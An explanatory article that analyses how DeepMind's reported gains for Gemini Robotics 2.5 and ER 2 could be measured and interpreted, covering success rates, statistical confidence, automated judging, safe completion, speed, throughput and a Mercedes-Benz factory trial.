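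Thirty trials of a frozen program also measure only that program. On the charger task, the program from an agent that could request guidance whenever it wanted succeeded 26 times, while the program from an agent that received all the guidance at the start succeeded 16 times. The ACE-CaP Team developed one program under each condition and acknowledges that a second attempt with the same method might have produced a much better or worse one. This problem is smaller when DeepMind compares Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an older model, because customers will use that model. It matters more if DeepMind wants to credit the improvement to a new training method.

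In another charger test, the agent refined its program through ten rounds of practice in a simulator before the program moved to the real robot. The program then failed all 30 trials before grasping the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones and lacked the real depth camera's blind spots at close range. According to the ACE-CaP Team, the program had probably come to depend on information that the robot didn't have. The program with the perfect score came from an agent that could use the simulator for particular questions while also testing on the real robot.

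DeepMind checked its simulator against real robots. But the more a developer tunes a model in a simulator, the more likely the model is to exploit the simulator's errors, so the developer needs to repeat the check with each new version.

### Using ER 2 as the judge

People have to watch every trial, or at least its video, and with thousands of trials this becomes a large part of the cost. An embodied reasoning model could do some of this reviewing, since judging a finished trial is similar to checking each step. Google reports that ER 2 can detect success and failure from raw video, so it can catch a spill or a slip during an attempt. Its predecessor used still images.

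Google's post gives percentages for two related abilities. One is progress classification, which sorts video frames into five bands of completion. ER 2 put 57.4% of frames in the correct band, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

How much this affects a progress score depends on the size of the mistakes. If ER 2 is never more than one band off, its scores would be wrong by about 0.09 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and random errors of that size largely cancel out over many trials. But a consistent bias would remain however many trials there are. For example, if ER 2 tends to score a nearly closed zip as closed, it will overrate every robot that leaves gaps.

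In moment finding, the task of picking out the frame where a key event happens, ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An evaluator could use this to find when the robot lets go of the bag and pass the next few frames to a person. An error of about a second is harmless in a two-minute trial unless the robot finishes right at the time limit. It would matter more in a task like stopping a pour before the cup overflows.

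The most important measure of ER 2 as a judge is how often it correctly decides whether a finished attempt succeeded, and neither figure gives that. A Google chart shows ER 2 ahead of other models at success detection, but the text of the post gives no percentage. A model also can't run the rice test from a video. If a gap isn't visible on camera, an automatic judge is applying the weaker rule that the bag only has to look sealed.

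Even a fairly good judge distorts a comparison. If *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the measured rate is

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If a judge recognises 95% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures, an old model with a true success rate of 40% gets a measured rate of 44%, and a new model with a true rate of 60% gets 61%. The measured relative gain is 39%, while the true gain is 50%. A judge with the same error rates for both models thus makes an improvement look smaller. But if the judge is more lenient with the new model, perhaps because that model's movements look more confident, the improvement can look larger than it is.

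The evaluator can correct for this by having people score a random sample of the trials with the full rule. The sample gives estimates of *s* and *f*, and then *p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The evaluator needs separate estimates for each model. If *s* and *f* are close, the correction is too unstable to use.

ER 2 should also not score trials in which it was the planner. As the planner, it ends an attempt when it classifies the bag as sealed. If that classification is wrong, it is likely to make the same mistake when it scores the trial, so the trials that most need an independent check would pass. For now, ER 2 is probably best used to identify obvious failures, such as a bag that is still wide open, while people score the rest.

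### Completing the task safely

If a robot seals the bag but knocks over a glass on the way, the trial still counts as a success under the rule above. A safe-completion rule adds conditions, such as that the robot may not touch the glass and that its hands must stop if a person comes within 30 centimetres. Every safe completion is also a success, so the safe-completion rate cannot exceed the success rate.

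The gap between success and safe success can be large. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) tested AI agents that follow written directions through buildings, with and without a guard that steps in before a likely collision. Tests of such agents commonly let them slide along an obstacle after hitting it. Collisions carry no penalty under that rule, so the guard did not change the success rate, but it raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. When a collision instead blocked the agent's way, the guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

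Some researchers report safety and success as separate rates. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this for robot arms working among obstacles in the SafeLIBERO benchmark. With the paper's safety method, the robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of trials and completed the task in 81.62%. A VLA without any safety method avoided collisions in 18.69%. These two rates don't show how often the robot did both in the same trial, which a safe-completion rate measures directly. If both rates cover the same trials, the robot could have completed the task safely in anywhere from about 64% to 82% of them, depending on how many of the collisions happened in trials that also failed.

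DeepMind reported that safe completion improved with Gemini Robotics 2.5 by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people. Both are probably relative gains, like the headline figures. The product page doesn't define safe completion or give either model's rates or the number of trials. DeepMind may have counted any contact as unsafe, or only contact that knocked something over, and the people may have been real, simulated or mannequins.

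The gains also don't show that the robots became more careful. The safe-completion rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that were safe. Suppose the old model completed 50% of its trials and 80% of those were safe, for a safe-completion rate of 40%. If the new model completes 67% and 80% of those are safe, the rate rises to about 54%. That is an improvement of about a third, even though a successful attempt is as likely to involve a collision as before. DeepMind reported gains of 30% to 100% in ordinary success, so greater competence alone could account for both safety figures. To rule this out, DeepMind would have to publish the success rate from the same trials or the number of collisions.

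Time limits are also harder to apply when people are near the robot. Google found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. If the clock keeps running during the stop, a robot that waits may fail a trial it could have passed by continuing to work. The evaluator should either pause the clock or have the person move the same way in every trial.

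It also matters which part of the system prevented the collision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. If a separate controller stops the arm before it hits a glass, the trial counts as free of collisions even if the VLA was about to cause one. That may be fine for a factory, which buys the whole system. But to credit the improvement to the new model, DeepMind would have to keep the other safeguards the same in both sets of trials.

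## Comparing success rates with the previous model

DeepMind's range of 30% to 100% could describe relative gains or gains in percentage points. If a robot sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of its attempts, a relative gain of 30% would raise that to 52%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would raise it to 70%.

The previous model's success rates help decide between the two readings, because a robot that already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve.

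### Applying the range to the July results

In July 2026, DeepMind published eleven success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, which is probably the baseline. eesel AI copied them from the launch page, and they also appear in gmagazine's repost of a MarkTechPost article. DeepMind got all eleven from a single trained version of the model, on three combinations of robot and hand. The table applies DeepMind's November range to each rate.

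| Task | Robot and hand | July 2026 | After a 30% relative gain | After a 100% relative gain | After a gain of 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo 2, SharpaWave | 92% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Precise insertion | Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | 89.6% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Kitting with varied tools | Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | 78.9% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
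| Pick up from a shelf | Apollo 2, Inspire | 76.3% | 99.2% | impossible | impossible |
| General pick and place | Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | 74.2% | 96.5% | impossible | impossible |
| Pick up from a table | Apollo 2, Inspire | 68.4% | 88.9% | impossible | 98.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Apollo 2, Inspire | 45.7% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 75.7% |
| Tie a trash bag | Apollo 2, SharpaWave | 44% | 57.2% | 88% | 74% |
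| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo 2, SharpaWave | 40% | 52% | 80% | 70% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo 2, SharpaWave | 36% | 46.8% | 72% | 66% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo 2, SharpaWave | 32% | 41.6% | 64% | 62% |

None of the eleven tasks could gain 100 percentage points, since the model had some success at all of them. Relative gains are also limited, because a success rate above 76.9% can't rise by 30% without passing 100%, and a rate above 50% can't double.

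DeepMind's range describes types of task, so group averages matter more here than single rows. In July, DeepMind's whole-body tasks averaged 63.5%, the multi-finger tasks 48.8% and the gripper tasks 80.9%. If DeepMind had repeated exactly these tests in November and reported a gain for each group, the gripper average could have risen by at most 24% relative to July, which is below the bottom of the range. Only the multi-finger average could have doubled, to 97.6%.

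The November evaluation therefore did not simply repeat the July one with Gemini Robotics 2 as the baseline. DeepMind may have used harder tasks, grouped them differently or compared the new model with an older, weaker one.

### Seven tasks from the November charts

*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives some of the missing November success rates. It lists both models' rates on seven tasks, apparently read from DeepMind's charts.

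| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% | 93 | undefined |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% | 46 | 159% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% | 52 | undefined |
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% | 95 | 1,900% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% | 70 | undefined |
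| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% | 62 | undefined |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% | 40 | undefined |

智东西 describes the first three as tasks with several steps or a lot of physical contact, and the other four as more complex dexterous work.

The earlier model never completed five of these tasks, and the new one completes all five at least some of the time. The new model also picked up the pastries every time. Its success rate at folding trousers rose from 0% to 40%. A laboratory may find this more exciting than a rise from 80% to 90% on an easier task, because the robot has done a job it could not do before, but someone who wants help with laundry would still see it fail three times out of five.

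The charted tasks' average success rate rose from 4.9% to 70.3%, a relative gain of more than 1,300%. If the headline range is relative, these tasks can't be typical of the whole set, and the remaining tasks (more than 190) must have gained far less on average. DeepMind seems to have charted tasks with striking improvements.

A few such tasks can still account for much of a headline improvement. Suppose a type has 50 tasks, including the four dexterous ones in the table, and its average success rate rises from 40% to 52%, a relative gain of 30%. The four tasks would supply about 45% of the improvement. The average for the other 46 would rise from 43% to 51%, a relative gain of 17%.

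### Whether the baseline was Gemini Robotics 2

Like the other reports, 智东西 does not name the baseline. One clue is the charted success rate for the dustpan task, which appears in both the July and November results. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% in July, while the November baseline scored 0%.

Luck is unlikely to explain this. A model with a true success rate of 32% has about a one in 2,200 chance of failing 20 times in a row, and even ten failures in a row have only about a 2% chance. Either the baseline was a different model or the November test was harder.

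The July task may have been easier, with larger pieces of rubbish or a looser rule for success. DeepMind may also have used a different hand, and a brush handle that five fingers can wrap around might slip in a gripper. 智东西 reports that the new model still runs on both the Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and the Franka Duo with grippers, but doesn't specify which robot did which task.

The baseline is probably Gemini Robotics 2, since developers normally compare a model with its direct predecessor. But these accounts don't confirm this, and the dustpan result is slight evidence against it. Adding the November percentages to the success rate on a July task would not reliably give the new model's rate on that task. The 52% to 80% for the ziplock bag illustrates what the claim would mean if it applied to that task, and is not a measurement of how well Gemini Robotics 2.5 seals bags.

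The planner could also have changed between the two sets of trials. eesel AI reproduces a July comparison in which DeepMind paired its embodied reasoning models with a real VLA. The pair scored 48.6% with the older planner, ER 1.6, and 60.0% with ER 2, a relative gain of 23% with apparently no change to the VLA. If the November tests used a planner, and the new VLA had a better one than the old VLA did, some of the headline gain is due to the planner. Picking up a pastry probably doesn't need a planner, but a task with several steps might.

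### Which reading fits better

At first sight, DeepMind's range of 30 to 100 seems to mean percentage points. The gains on the seven charted tasks run from 40 to 95 points, all within that range, while the two relative gains that can be calculated, 159% and 1,900%, are outside it. If the range described individual tasks, it could not refer to relative gains.

If the range were in percentage points and covered every individual task, each of the more than 200 tasks would have gained at least 30 points, so none could have started above 70%. That is unlikely, because a set that broad would normally include some tasks that the old model already did well. The range could be in points for individual tasks only if DeepMind was describing a selection of them. A range in points is even less plausible for whole types of task, since one type would have had to go from 0% to 100%.

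If the gains are relative, no such coincidences are necessary. The success rate for a task type could double from 35% to 70% while a few of its tasks rose from 0% to 60% or 90% and many others barely changed. 智东西 also uses the Chinese word for "relative" when it reports the range, though the reporter may have added the word, since 凤凰网 cites the same DeepMind post without it. The gain in speed, which DeepMind reported alongside the gain in success, can only be relative.

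DeepMind probably meant relative gains in the average success rate for broad types of task. It could also have meant percentage points, since that reading matches the seven charted tasks fairly closely. Knowing each model's average success rate for each type would settle the question.

If the range refers to relative improvements, the old model's average success rate was at most 76.9% on every type of task, and at most 50% on the type where the average doubled. The new model's averages could still be almost any percentage.

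### How averaging changes the headline

The success rate for a type of task depends on how its tasks are averaged. In the July results, Gemini Robotics 2 averages 61.6% if each of the eleven tasks counts equally, and 64.4% if each of the three groups does. The second figure is higher because the gripper group has only three tasks but makes up a third of the average.

An evaluator can also count each trial equally, which gives the most weight to the tasks the robot attempted most often. If DeepMind had run 100 trials of every gripper task and 25 of every other task, this average would be 70.3%. Engineers have a reason to run more pick-and-place trials, since a block is quicker to put back than a pile of rubbish. eesel AI similarly shows how the choice of tasks affects the average, with a calculator that lets readers pick which July tasks to include. The four tasks with the highest success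 rates average 84.2%.

None of this has to distort a comparison if both models' results are weighted the same way across tasks. But pooling all the trials can mislead when the models attempt the tasks in different proportions. Suppose two models each succeed in 80% of trials on an easy task and 20% on a hard one. The old model makes 20 attempts at the easy task and 80 at the hard one, so it succeeds 32 times in 100. The new model makes 80 easy attempts and 20 hard ones, so it succeeds 68 times. The pooled success rate more than doubles, even though the new model is no better at either task. Calculating each task's success rate first and then averaging those rates prevents this.

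There are also two ways to calculate a relative gain across several tasks. An evaluator can average the success rates and then calculate one gain, or calculate a gain for each task and average those. The results can be very different. For example, a type might have 20 tasks, with the pastry task rising from 5% to 100% and the other 19 staying at 50%. The average success rate would rise from 47.8% to 52.5%, a relative gain of 10%. The average of the 20 separate gains would be 95%, close to DeepMind's upper figure.

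Averaging the tasks' separate relative gains works even worse when some tasks started at 0%. A relative gain can't be calculated from 0%, so the evaluator must leave those tasks out, and the headline figure then omits some of the most important improvements. DeepMind had at least five such tasks in its set, so it would have had good reason to average the success rates first, but the reports don't give its method.

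### How many trials one comparison needs

A measured success rate is an estimate of the rate that the robot would show over a very large number of trials. Evaluators usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of trials. With a measured rate *p* and *n* trials, it runs between

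(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 20 trials, its measured rate is 40% and the interval is about 22% to 61%. That is too wide to distinguish a robot that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), is unreliable for results like those in the November charts. For a robot with no successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the robot could never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. A robot with a true success rate of 10% has about a one in eight chance of failing all 20 trials, so the old model may occasionally be able to do a task even if it had no successes in the test.

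The percentages give some indication of how many trials DeepMind ran. All five July rates for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 trials per task. With 50 trials, the rates could be any multiple of 2%, so all five would be multiples of 4% only by chance. If DeepMind rounded to the nearest whole percentage and gave no partial credit, the old model's November rate of 5% on the pastry task required at least 19 trials.

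If the robot attempted each task 25 times, the confidence interval is about 17% to 52% for the dustpan task's 32% success rate and about 23% to 59% for the ziplock task's 40%. These intervals overlap too much for the July chart to show which task is harder for the robot. Unscrewing a bulb is easier for it than screwing one in, because the difference between 23 and 9 successes out of 25 is too large to be due to chance.

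Planning a comparison requires working in the other direction, from the size of the improvement to the number of trials. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials per model is then about

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*b* − *a*)²

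where *a* is the old success rate, *b* the new one and *q* the average of the two.

For the ziplock bag, detecting a rise from 40% to 52% takes about 270 trials per model, while detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 23. The second difference is a little over three times as large, and the formula squares the difference, so the number of trials falls by a factor of almost 12.

At five minutes per trial, including the reset, 270 trials with each of two models take 45 hours of robot time. Doing this for 200 tasks would keep one robot running day and night for just over a year. With only 25 trials per model, a real improvement from 40% to 52% would pass the usual significance test only about 13% of the time. So a test of ordinary size will rarely detect a 30% relative gain on a single task of this difficulty, though it will usually detect a doubling.

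Most of the seven charted improvements are large enough to be convincing even with few trials. If DeepMind ran 20 trials per model, the previous model would have succeeded 0 times on the trousers task and the new one 8 times. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The mug result is less certain, because DeepMind had so many tasks to choose from. If both models had a true success rate of 50% on each of 200 tasks, and each model had 20 trials per task, the largest gain would typically be about 40 to 45 points by chance alone. The mug's gain was 46 points. The new model probably is better with mugs, given how much it improved elsewhere, but an evaluator who picks out the largest gains should repeat those trials before publishing the numbers. The repeat will usually show a somewhat smaller gain.

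### Pooling many tasks

A laboratory that can't run 270 trials per task can still measure an overall improvement. Suppose it tests both models on the same 50 tasks with ten trials each, and the true success rate rises from 40% to 52% on every task. The measured difference on any one task will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, so the new model will do worse than the old one on quite a few tasks by chance.

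Averaged over all 50 tasks, the typical error shrinks to 22 divided by the square root of 50, or about 3 points. The 12-point gain is almost four times that, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The laboratory has shown that the new model is better on the whole set, but not that it is better at any particular task.

A simple check is to count the tasks on which each model had the higher success rate, ignoring the size of the difference. If the two models were equally good, each would do better on about half of the tasks, leaving out ties. The probability that the new model would do better on 36 or more of 50 tasks would then be well under 1%. DeepMind could publish such a count in one sentence, and readers would learn more from it than from the two ends of a range.

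The calculation above assumed that every task improved by the same amount, but real tasks improve by different amounts. Suppose the true gains average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. If the gains follow a bell curve, about 27% of the tasks got worse, even though the overall improvement is real. A customer who needs one of those tasks would be better off with the old model but couldn't tell this from the pooled figure.

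When the average gain is applied to tasks outside the test set, this variation raises its typical error from about 3 points to about 4. The improvement would still be clearly larger than the error.

Splitting the set into types makes the results noisier, because each type has fewer trials. If there were six types of about 33 tasks each, with ten trials per task and model, and the success rate truly rose from 40% to 64% in all six, the true relative gain would be 60% in each type. Because of luck, the measured gains would typically range from about 44% to 76%, which could be mistaken for a real difference between types. DeepMind's range is much wider, so with similar numbers of trials the types probably did differ. With fewer trials, luck would explain more of the range.

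### Counting failures near the top

The same relative gain in success rate eliminates a larger share of failures when the starting rate is higher. A 30% gain from 40% to 52% reduces failures from 60 in 100 attempts to 48. The same gain on the July pick-and-place result would raise success from 74.2% to 96.5%, reducing failures from 25.8 in 100 to 3.5, about a seventh as many. For picking objects from a shelf, a 30% gain from 76.3% would reduce failures from 23.7 in 100 to less than one.

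When the success rate is above about 70%, the failure rate is usually more useful. Each failure can mean a dropped part or a minute of a technician's time, and even a large fall in failures changes the success rate relatively little. If a robot made 1,000 picks a day, a technician would have to deal with 258 failures at a 74.2% success rate and 35 at 96.5%. At a minute per failure, that would take more than four hours a day at the lower rate and 35 minutes at the higher one.

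Failure rates are less informative when success rates are low. On trousers, the new model's rise from 0% to 40% cuts failures by only 40%, which understates the gain for a robot that has acquired a new skill. Odds, the number of successes per failure, allow a more even comparison between low and high success rates. Going from 40% to 52% multiplies the odds by 1.6, and going from 74.2% to 96.5% multiplies them by 9.5. On the mug task, going from 29% to 75% multiplies them by 7.3, so by this measure the improvement is nearly as large as the one from 74.2% to 96.5%, which cut failures sevenfold. However, this comparison doesn't work when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which rules out six of the seven charted tasks.

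Low failure rates also take many trials to measure. If a robot fails 4 times in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval for its true failure rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. For the technician with 1,000 picks a day, that would mean between 16 and 98 failures a day.

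## Measuring how fast the robot works

The number of jobs a factory robot finishes depends on its speed as well as its success rate. DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20% to 30% faster, presumably compared with the same earlier model. The accounts of the evaluation don't include times for either model.

### More speed or less time

"30% faster" can mean that the robot works at 1.3 times its old speed or that it needs 30% less time. For a task that used to take 60 seconds, the results differ by a few seconds:

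| Meaning of "faster" | New time at 20% | New time at 30% | Tasks per hour, without breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More speed | 50 seconds | 46 seconds | 72 to 78 |
| Less time | 48 seconds | 42 seconds | 75 to 86 |

凤凰网, citing DeepMind's blog, writes that "completion speed" rose by 20% to 30%. Taken literally, this means the 60-second task would now take 46 to 50 seconds. But this is a Chinese paraphrase of an English post, and English speakers use "faster" loosely to mean either higher speed or less time. The literal reading is also the more cautious one, since it gives the smaller improvement.

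The word "completion" suggests that DeepMind timed whole tasks, not just the arm's movement. If the robot stands still for 20 seconds of a 60-second task, making its arm move 30% faster cuts the total to about 51 seconds, so the robot does the whole task only 18% faster.

It's also unclear what the range covers. 凤凰网 says that the gain in success depends on the type of task but doesn't say whether the gain in speed does too, so 20% and 30% could be the results for two types of task, two robots or two ways of averaging. The averaging method matters as much here as it does for success rates. If a robot halves the time for a 10-second pick but still takes five minutes to tidy a table, its average speed gain across the two jobs is 50%, but their total time falls by less than 2%.

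### Which attempts to time

Evaluators usually time only successful trials, because a robot can fail quickly without completing the task. Comparing average times can then mislead when the two models succeed at different tasks. Suppose the old model can take down a mug in 20 seconds but can't fold trousers, while the new model takes down the mug in 16 seconds and folds the trousers in 90. If the new model succeeds equally often at both tasks, its average time is 53 seconds, compared with 20 for the old model. The new model looks much slower, but it is 25% faster at the only task both can do.

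This problem must have come up in the 2.5 evaluation. The old model never completed five of the seven tasks DeepMind charted, so it has no completion times for them. On the pastry task, it succeeded in 5% of its trials, which would give only one completion time if there were 20 trials.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the speed gain separately for each task that both models complete, and then averaging those gains. Even within one task, the evaluator should compare trials that began from the same arrangement. Otherwise the old model's times may come mostly from flat bags, while the new model's also include crumpled bags, which took longer.

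Recovery from mistakes creates a similar problem. Google reports that ER 2 lets a robot retry a failed step without restarting the job. Suppose the old model seals 40 of 100 bags, taking 60 seconds for each, and fails whenever the zip slips. The new model seals the same 40 just as fast and another 20 on a second try, taking 80 seconds for each of those. Its average time for a sealed bag is now 67 seconds, so it looks slower than the old model. The difference disappears if the evaluator compares only the 40 bags that both models sealed.

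A time limit can make a gain in speed look smaller than it is. For example, an old model might seal every bag eventually, with times spread evenly between 50 and 170 seconds, and a new model might need 20% less time in each case. Under a two-minute limit, the evaluator counts attempts that run over as failures and leaves them out of the average. The old model then averages 85 seconds and the new one 80, a saving of only 6%. The success rate rises from 58% to 83%, entirely because the new model is faster. The median over all attempts, with each timeout counted as "longer than two minutes", would still show the full 20% saving.

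Comparing only matched successes leaves less data. If the old model seals 40% of bags and the new one 52%, and their successes are unrelated, both will succeed in only about five of 25 matched pairs of trials. Those pairs will also tend to be easy, so the result describes how fast the robots are when things go well.

Still, a gain in speed is usually easier to detect than a gain in success rate, because evaluators record a time for every successful trial, not only that it succeeded. If successful times typically vary by 15 seconds around the average, an evaluator needs about 35 successes from each model to detect a drop in average time from 60 seconds to 50 at the usual statistical standard. Detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 52% took about 270 trials per model.

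### Completed tasks per hour

Speed and success can be combined into throughput, the number of tasks the robot completes in an hour:

throughput = 3,600 × *p* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *t* is the number of seconds a success takes, and *f* is the number of seconds a failure takes, including the reset. The denominator is the average time per attempt.

Suppose a robot seals 40% of its ziplock bags, as Gemini Robotics 2 did in July, and each success takes 60 seconds. (The times are invented.) A failed attempt lasts 90 seconds, and a technician then needs 60 seconds to clear up the rice and lay out a new bag, so each failure takes 150 seconds in total. If the robot works 25% faster, a success takes 48 seconds and a failure takes 132, because the technician still needs 60 seconds.

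| Change | Success rate | Bags sealed per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 12.6 |
| 25% more speed | 40% | 14.6 |
| 30% relative gain in success | 52% | 18.1 |
| Both | 52% | 21.2 |
| Success rate doubled | 80% | 36.9 |
| Success rate doubled and 25% more speed | 80% | 44.4 |

Increasing speed alone raises this robot's throughput by only 16%, because failures take up most of the hour and much of that time is spent by the technician. A 30% relative increase in the robot's success rate raises throughput by 44%.

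For a reliable robot, however, increasing speed can help more than reducing failures. With the same times and the 89.6% success rate that the Franka Duo reached on precise insertion, a 25% increase in speed raises throughput by 22%, while halving the number of failures raises it by 13%. DeepMind's speed figure therefore matters more to a buyer with an easy task, and the success figure matters more to a buyer with a hard one.

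Throughput matters less on a production line with a fixed pace. If the line needs a part every 50 seconds, a robot that takes 49 is as useful as one that takes 40, but one that takes 55 delays the rest of the line. 凤凰网 notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the pace of the line for its factory trial at Mercedes-Benz.

### Thirty minutes for a completed task

Failures can take up an even larger share of the time than in the ziplock example. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, includes timing figures from RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots. On the benchmark's hardest tasks, the best large language model fully completes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees.

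These figures seem to include the failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, within a year the best model will complete about nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each, "purely by failing less". At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about one in four, and each completed task would take about 40% of the current time and cost. Both projections are consistent with attempts that still last three minutes, so a completed task could take a tenth of the time without the robot's arm moving any faster.

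If failures last as long as successes and resets take no time, throughput is proportional to speed times success rate. DeepMind's lower figures, a 20% gain in speed and a 30% gain in success rate, would then multiply throughput by 1.56, and its upper figures would multiply it by 2.6. Those gains would cut Playground's 30 minutes to between 12 and 19 minutes. Most of the saving would come from the higher success rate, unless both gains were near the bottom of their ranges.

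The RoboDojo-RC figures are in minutes and dollars, so a buyer can compare them with the cost of other ways to do the job, which isn't possible with a percentage gain over an unknown time. They aren't an estimate of how long Gemini Robotics 2.5 takes, though, because the tasks are different and Playground's leading language models control a robot by writing code.

### Why robots are slow

Computation takes up part of the time. In the simplest arrangement, the robot makes one short movement, then waits while the VLA computes the next. If each movement lasts a second and the model takes 0.3 seconds to compute it, the robot stands still for 23% of the time. Cutting the computation to 0.05 seconds would make the whole job 24% faster, well within DeepMind's range, without changing how fast the arm moves. Running the model on a distant server adds a network delay. Parada presents the small On-Device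 2 model partly as a way to avoid this delay.

Engineers can have the model compute the next stretch of movement while the arm is still carrying out the last one, but the model then works from an old picture. A hand travelling at 50 centimetres per second moves 15 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, so the new command may no longer suit the hand's position. Moving slowly keeps this error small.

The training recordings also affect the robot's speed. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster* that a robot that learns by imitation normally works at roughly the speed of its demonstrations. People who operate a robot remotely tend to move carefully, because they often can't feel what its fingers touch and have to judge distances by eye. If they stop to check whether the two halves of a zip line up, the robot may learn to stop there too.

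Playing the learned movements back at double speed doesn't reliably work. The motors fall further behind their commands, and a loose object such as a ribbon swings differently. Consecutive camera images also differ more than they did in training, which can lead the model to misjudge what to do.

Contact is another reason for a robot to move cautiously. If it takes a tenth of a second to react after touching a table, a finger moving at 5 centimetres per second travels another half a centimetre, while one moving at 20 centimetres per second travels another 2 centimetres. A soft fingertip can absorb half a centimetre, but 2 centimetres may be enough to knock over a glass or crush a strawberry.

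In July, DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini Robotics 2 was slow. After describing how Apollo 2 carried the watering can to the shelves, Parada wrote that DeepMind's robots "have more to advance in movement speed". The post also listed speed and precision as things DeepMind was still improving to reach human-level dexterity. The Next Web discussed the release's limits under the heading "Impressive, and still slow".

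The November result is progress, but perhaps not on the problem raised in July. The July remark was about a walking humanoid, and the reports on 2.5 don't specify which robots became faster. A two-armed table robot could account for most of the gain. DeepMind also didn't present speed as the main improvement. The one-sentence summary of Parada's announcement lists dexterity, reliability and safety.

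### Running learned skills faster

Georgia Tech researchers' system, Speed Adaptation for Imitation Learning (SAIL), ran learned skills at up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations on physical robots and up to four times in simulation, according to Nordqvist. At 3.2 times the speed, a 60-second task takes about 19 seconds.

SAIL combines four functions, each of which deals with something that goes wrong at high speed:

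- It smooths the movements, so that the arm doesn't jerk where one stretch of movement meets the next.
- It tracks the motion targets closely, which keeps a fast arm from cutting corners on its way to the zip.
- It changes speed with the difficulty of the action. The robot can rush towards the bag and slow down to line up the two halves.
- It allows for delays in the hardware, so that each command still fits the arm's position when it takes effect.

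Engineers don't need to retrain the robot for each speed. Shreyas Kousik, who co-led the study, said that "sometimes slowing down is the right decision".

The team tested SAIL in simulation and on two kinds of physical robot. The 12 tasks included stacking cups, folding cloth, plating fruit and packing food. In most tests, robots worked three to four times as fast as standard imitation-learning systems without losing accuracy. The best result on a physical robot was 3.2 times, so any higher figures must come from simulation. Wiping a whiteboard was the exception, because the robot had to keep the eraser pressed against the surface and did so less reliably at higher speeds. Sealing a ziplock bag also needs steady pressure, so SAIL might not speed that up much either.

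SAIL's gain is far larger than DeepMind's 20% to 30%, but it was measured against a different baseline. The Georgia Tech team compared SAIL with robots working at about the pace of their demonstrations. DeepMind compared two of its own models, and the older one may already have been faster than its demonstrators. SAIL also only speeds up tasks a robot has already learned, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned tasks its predecessor always failed.

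Even tripling a robot's speed has a limited effect on throughput if the robot often fails. If SAIL made the ziplock robot 3.2 times faster without changing its 40% success rate, throughput would rise from 12.6 bags an hour to about 24. Doubling the success rate at the old speed gave 37 bags an hour. At the insertion task's 89.6% success rate, the same speedup would raise throughput from 47 tasks an hour to 124.

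## Testing outside DeepMind's laboratory

DeepMind measured the success rates and speeds of Gemini Robotics 2.5 in its own laboratory. These results would be more convincing if the robot also did well in a real workplace, or if independent testers got similar results. DeepMind has reported one workplace trial, at two Mercedes-Benz plants. No one appears to have published an independent test of Gemini Robotics 2.5, although several groups now evaluate AI models that control robots.

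### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

In the trial, the humanoid Apollo 2 prepared parts on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. DeepMind worked with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, the robot's manufacturer. The task, called kitting, was to pick parts from bulk containers and arrange them in the order an assembly line needs.

The parts were metal brackets. Abel explains that they lay in randomly filled containers and that the robot had to put them on trays in the order the cars coming down the line needed them. For example, if the next three cars needed brackets A, C and A, the tray had to hold them in that order, even if a B was on top of the pile. The robot had to recognise the right bracket, separate it from its neighbours and place it in the right slot.

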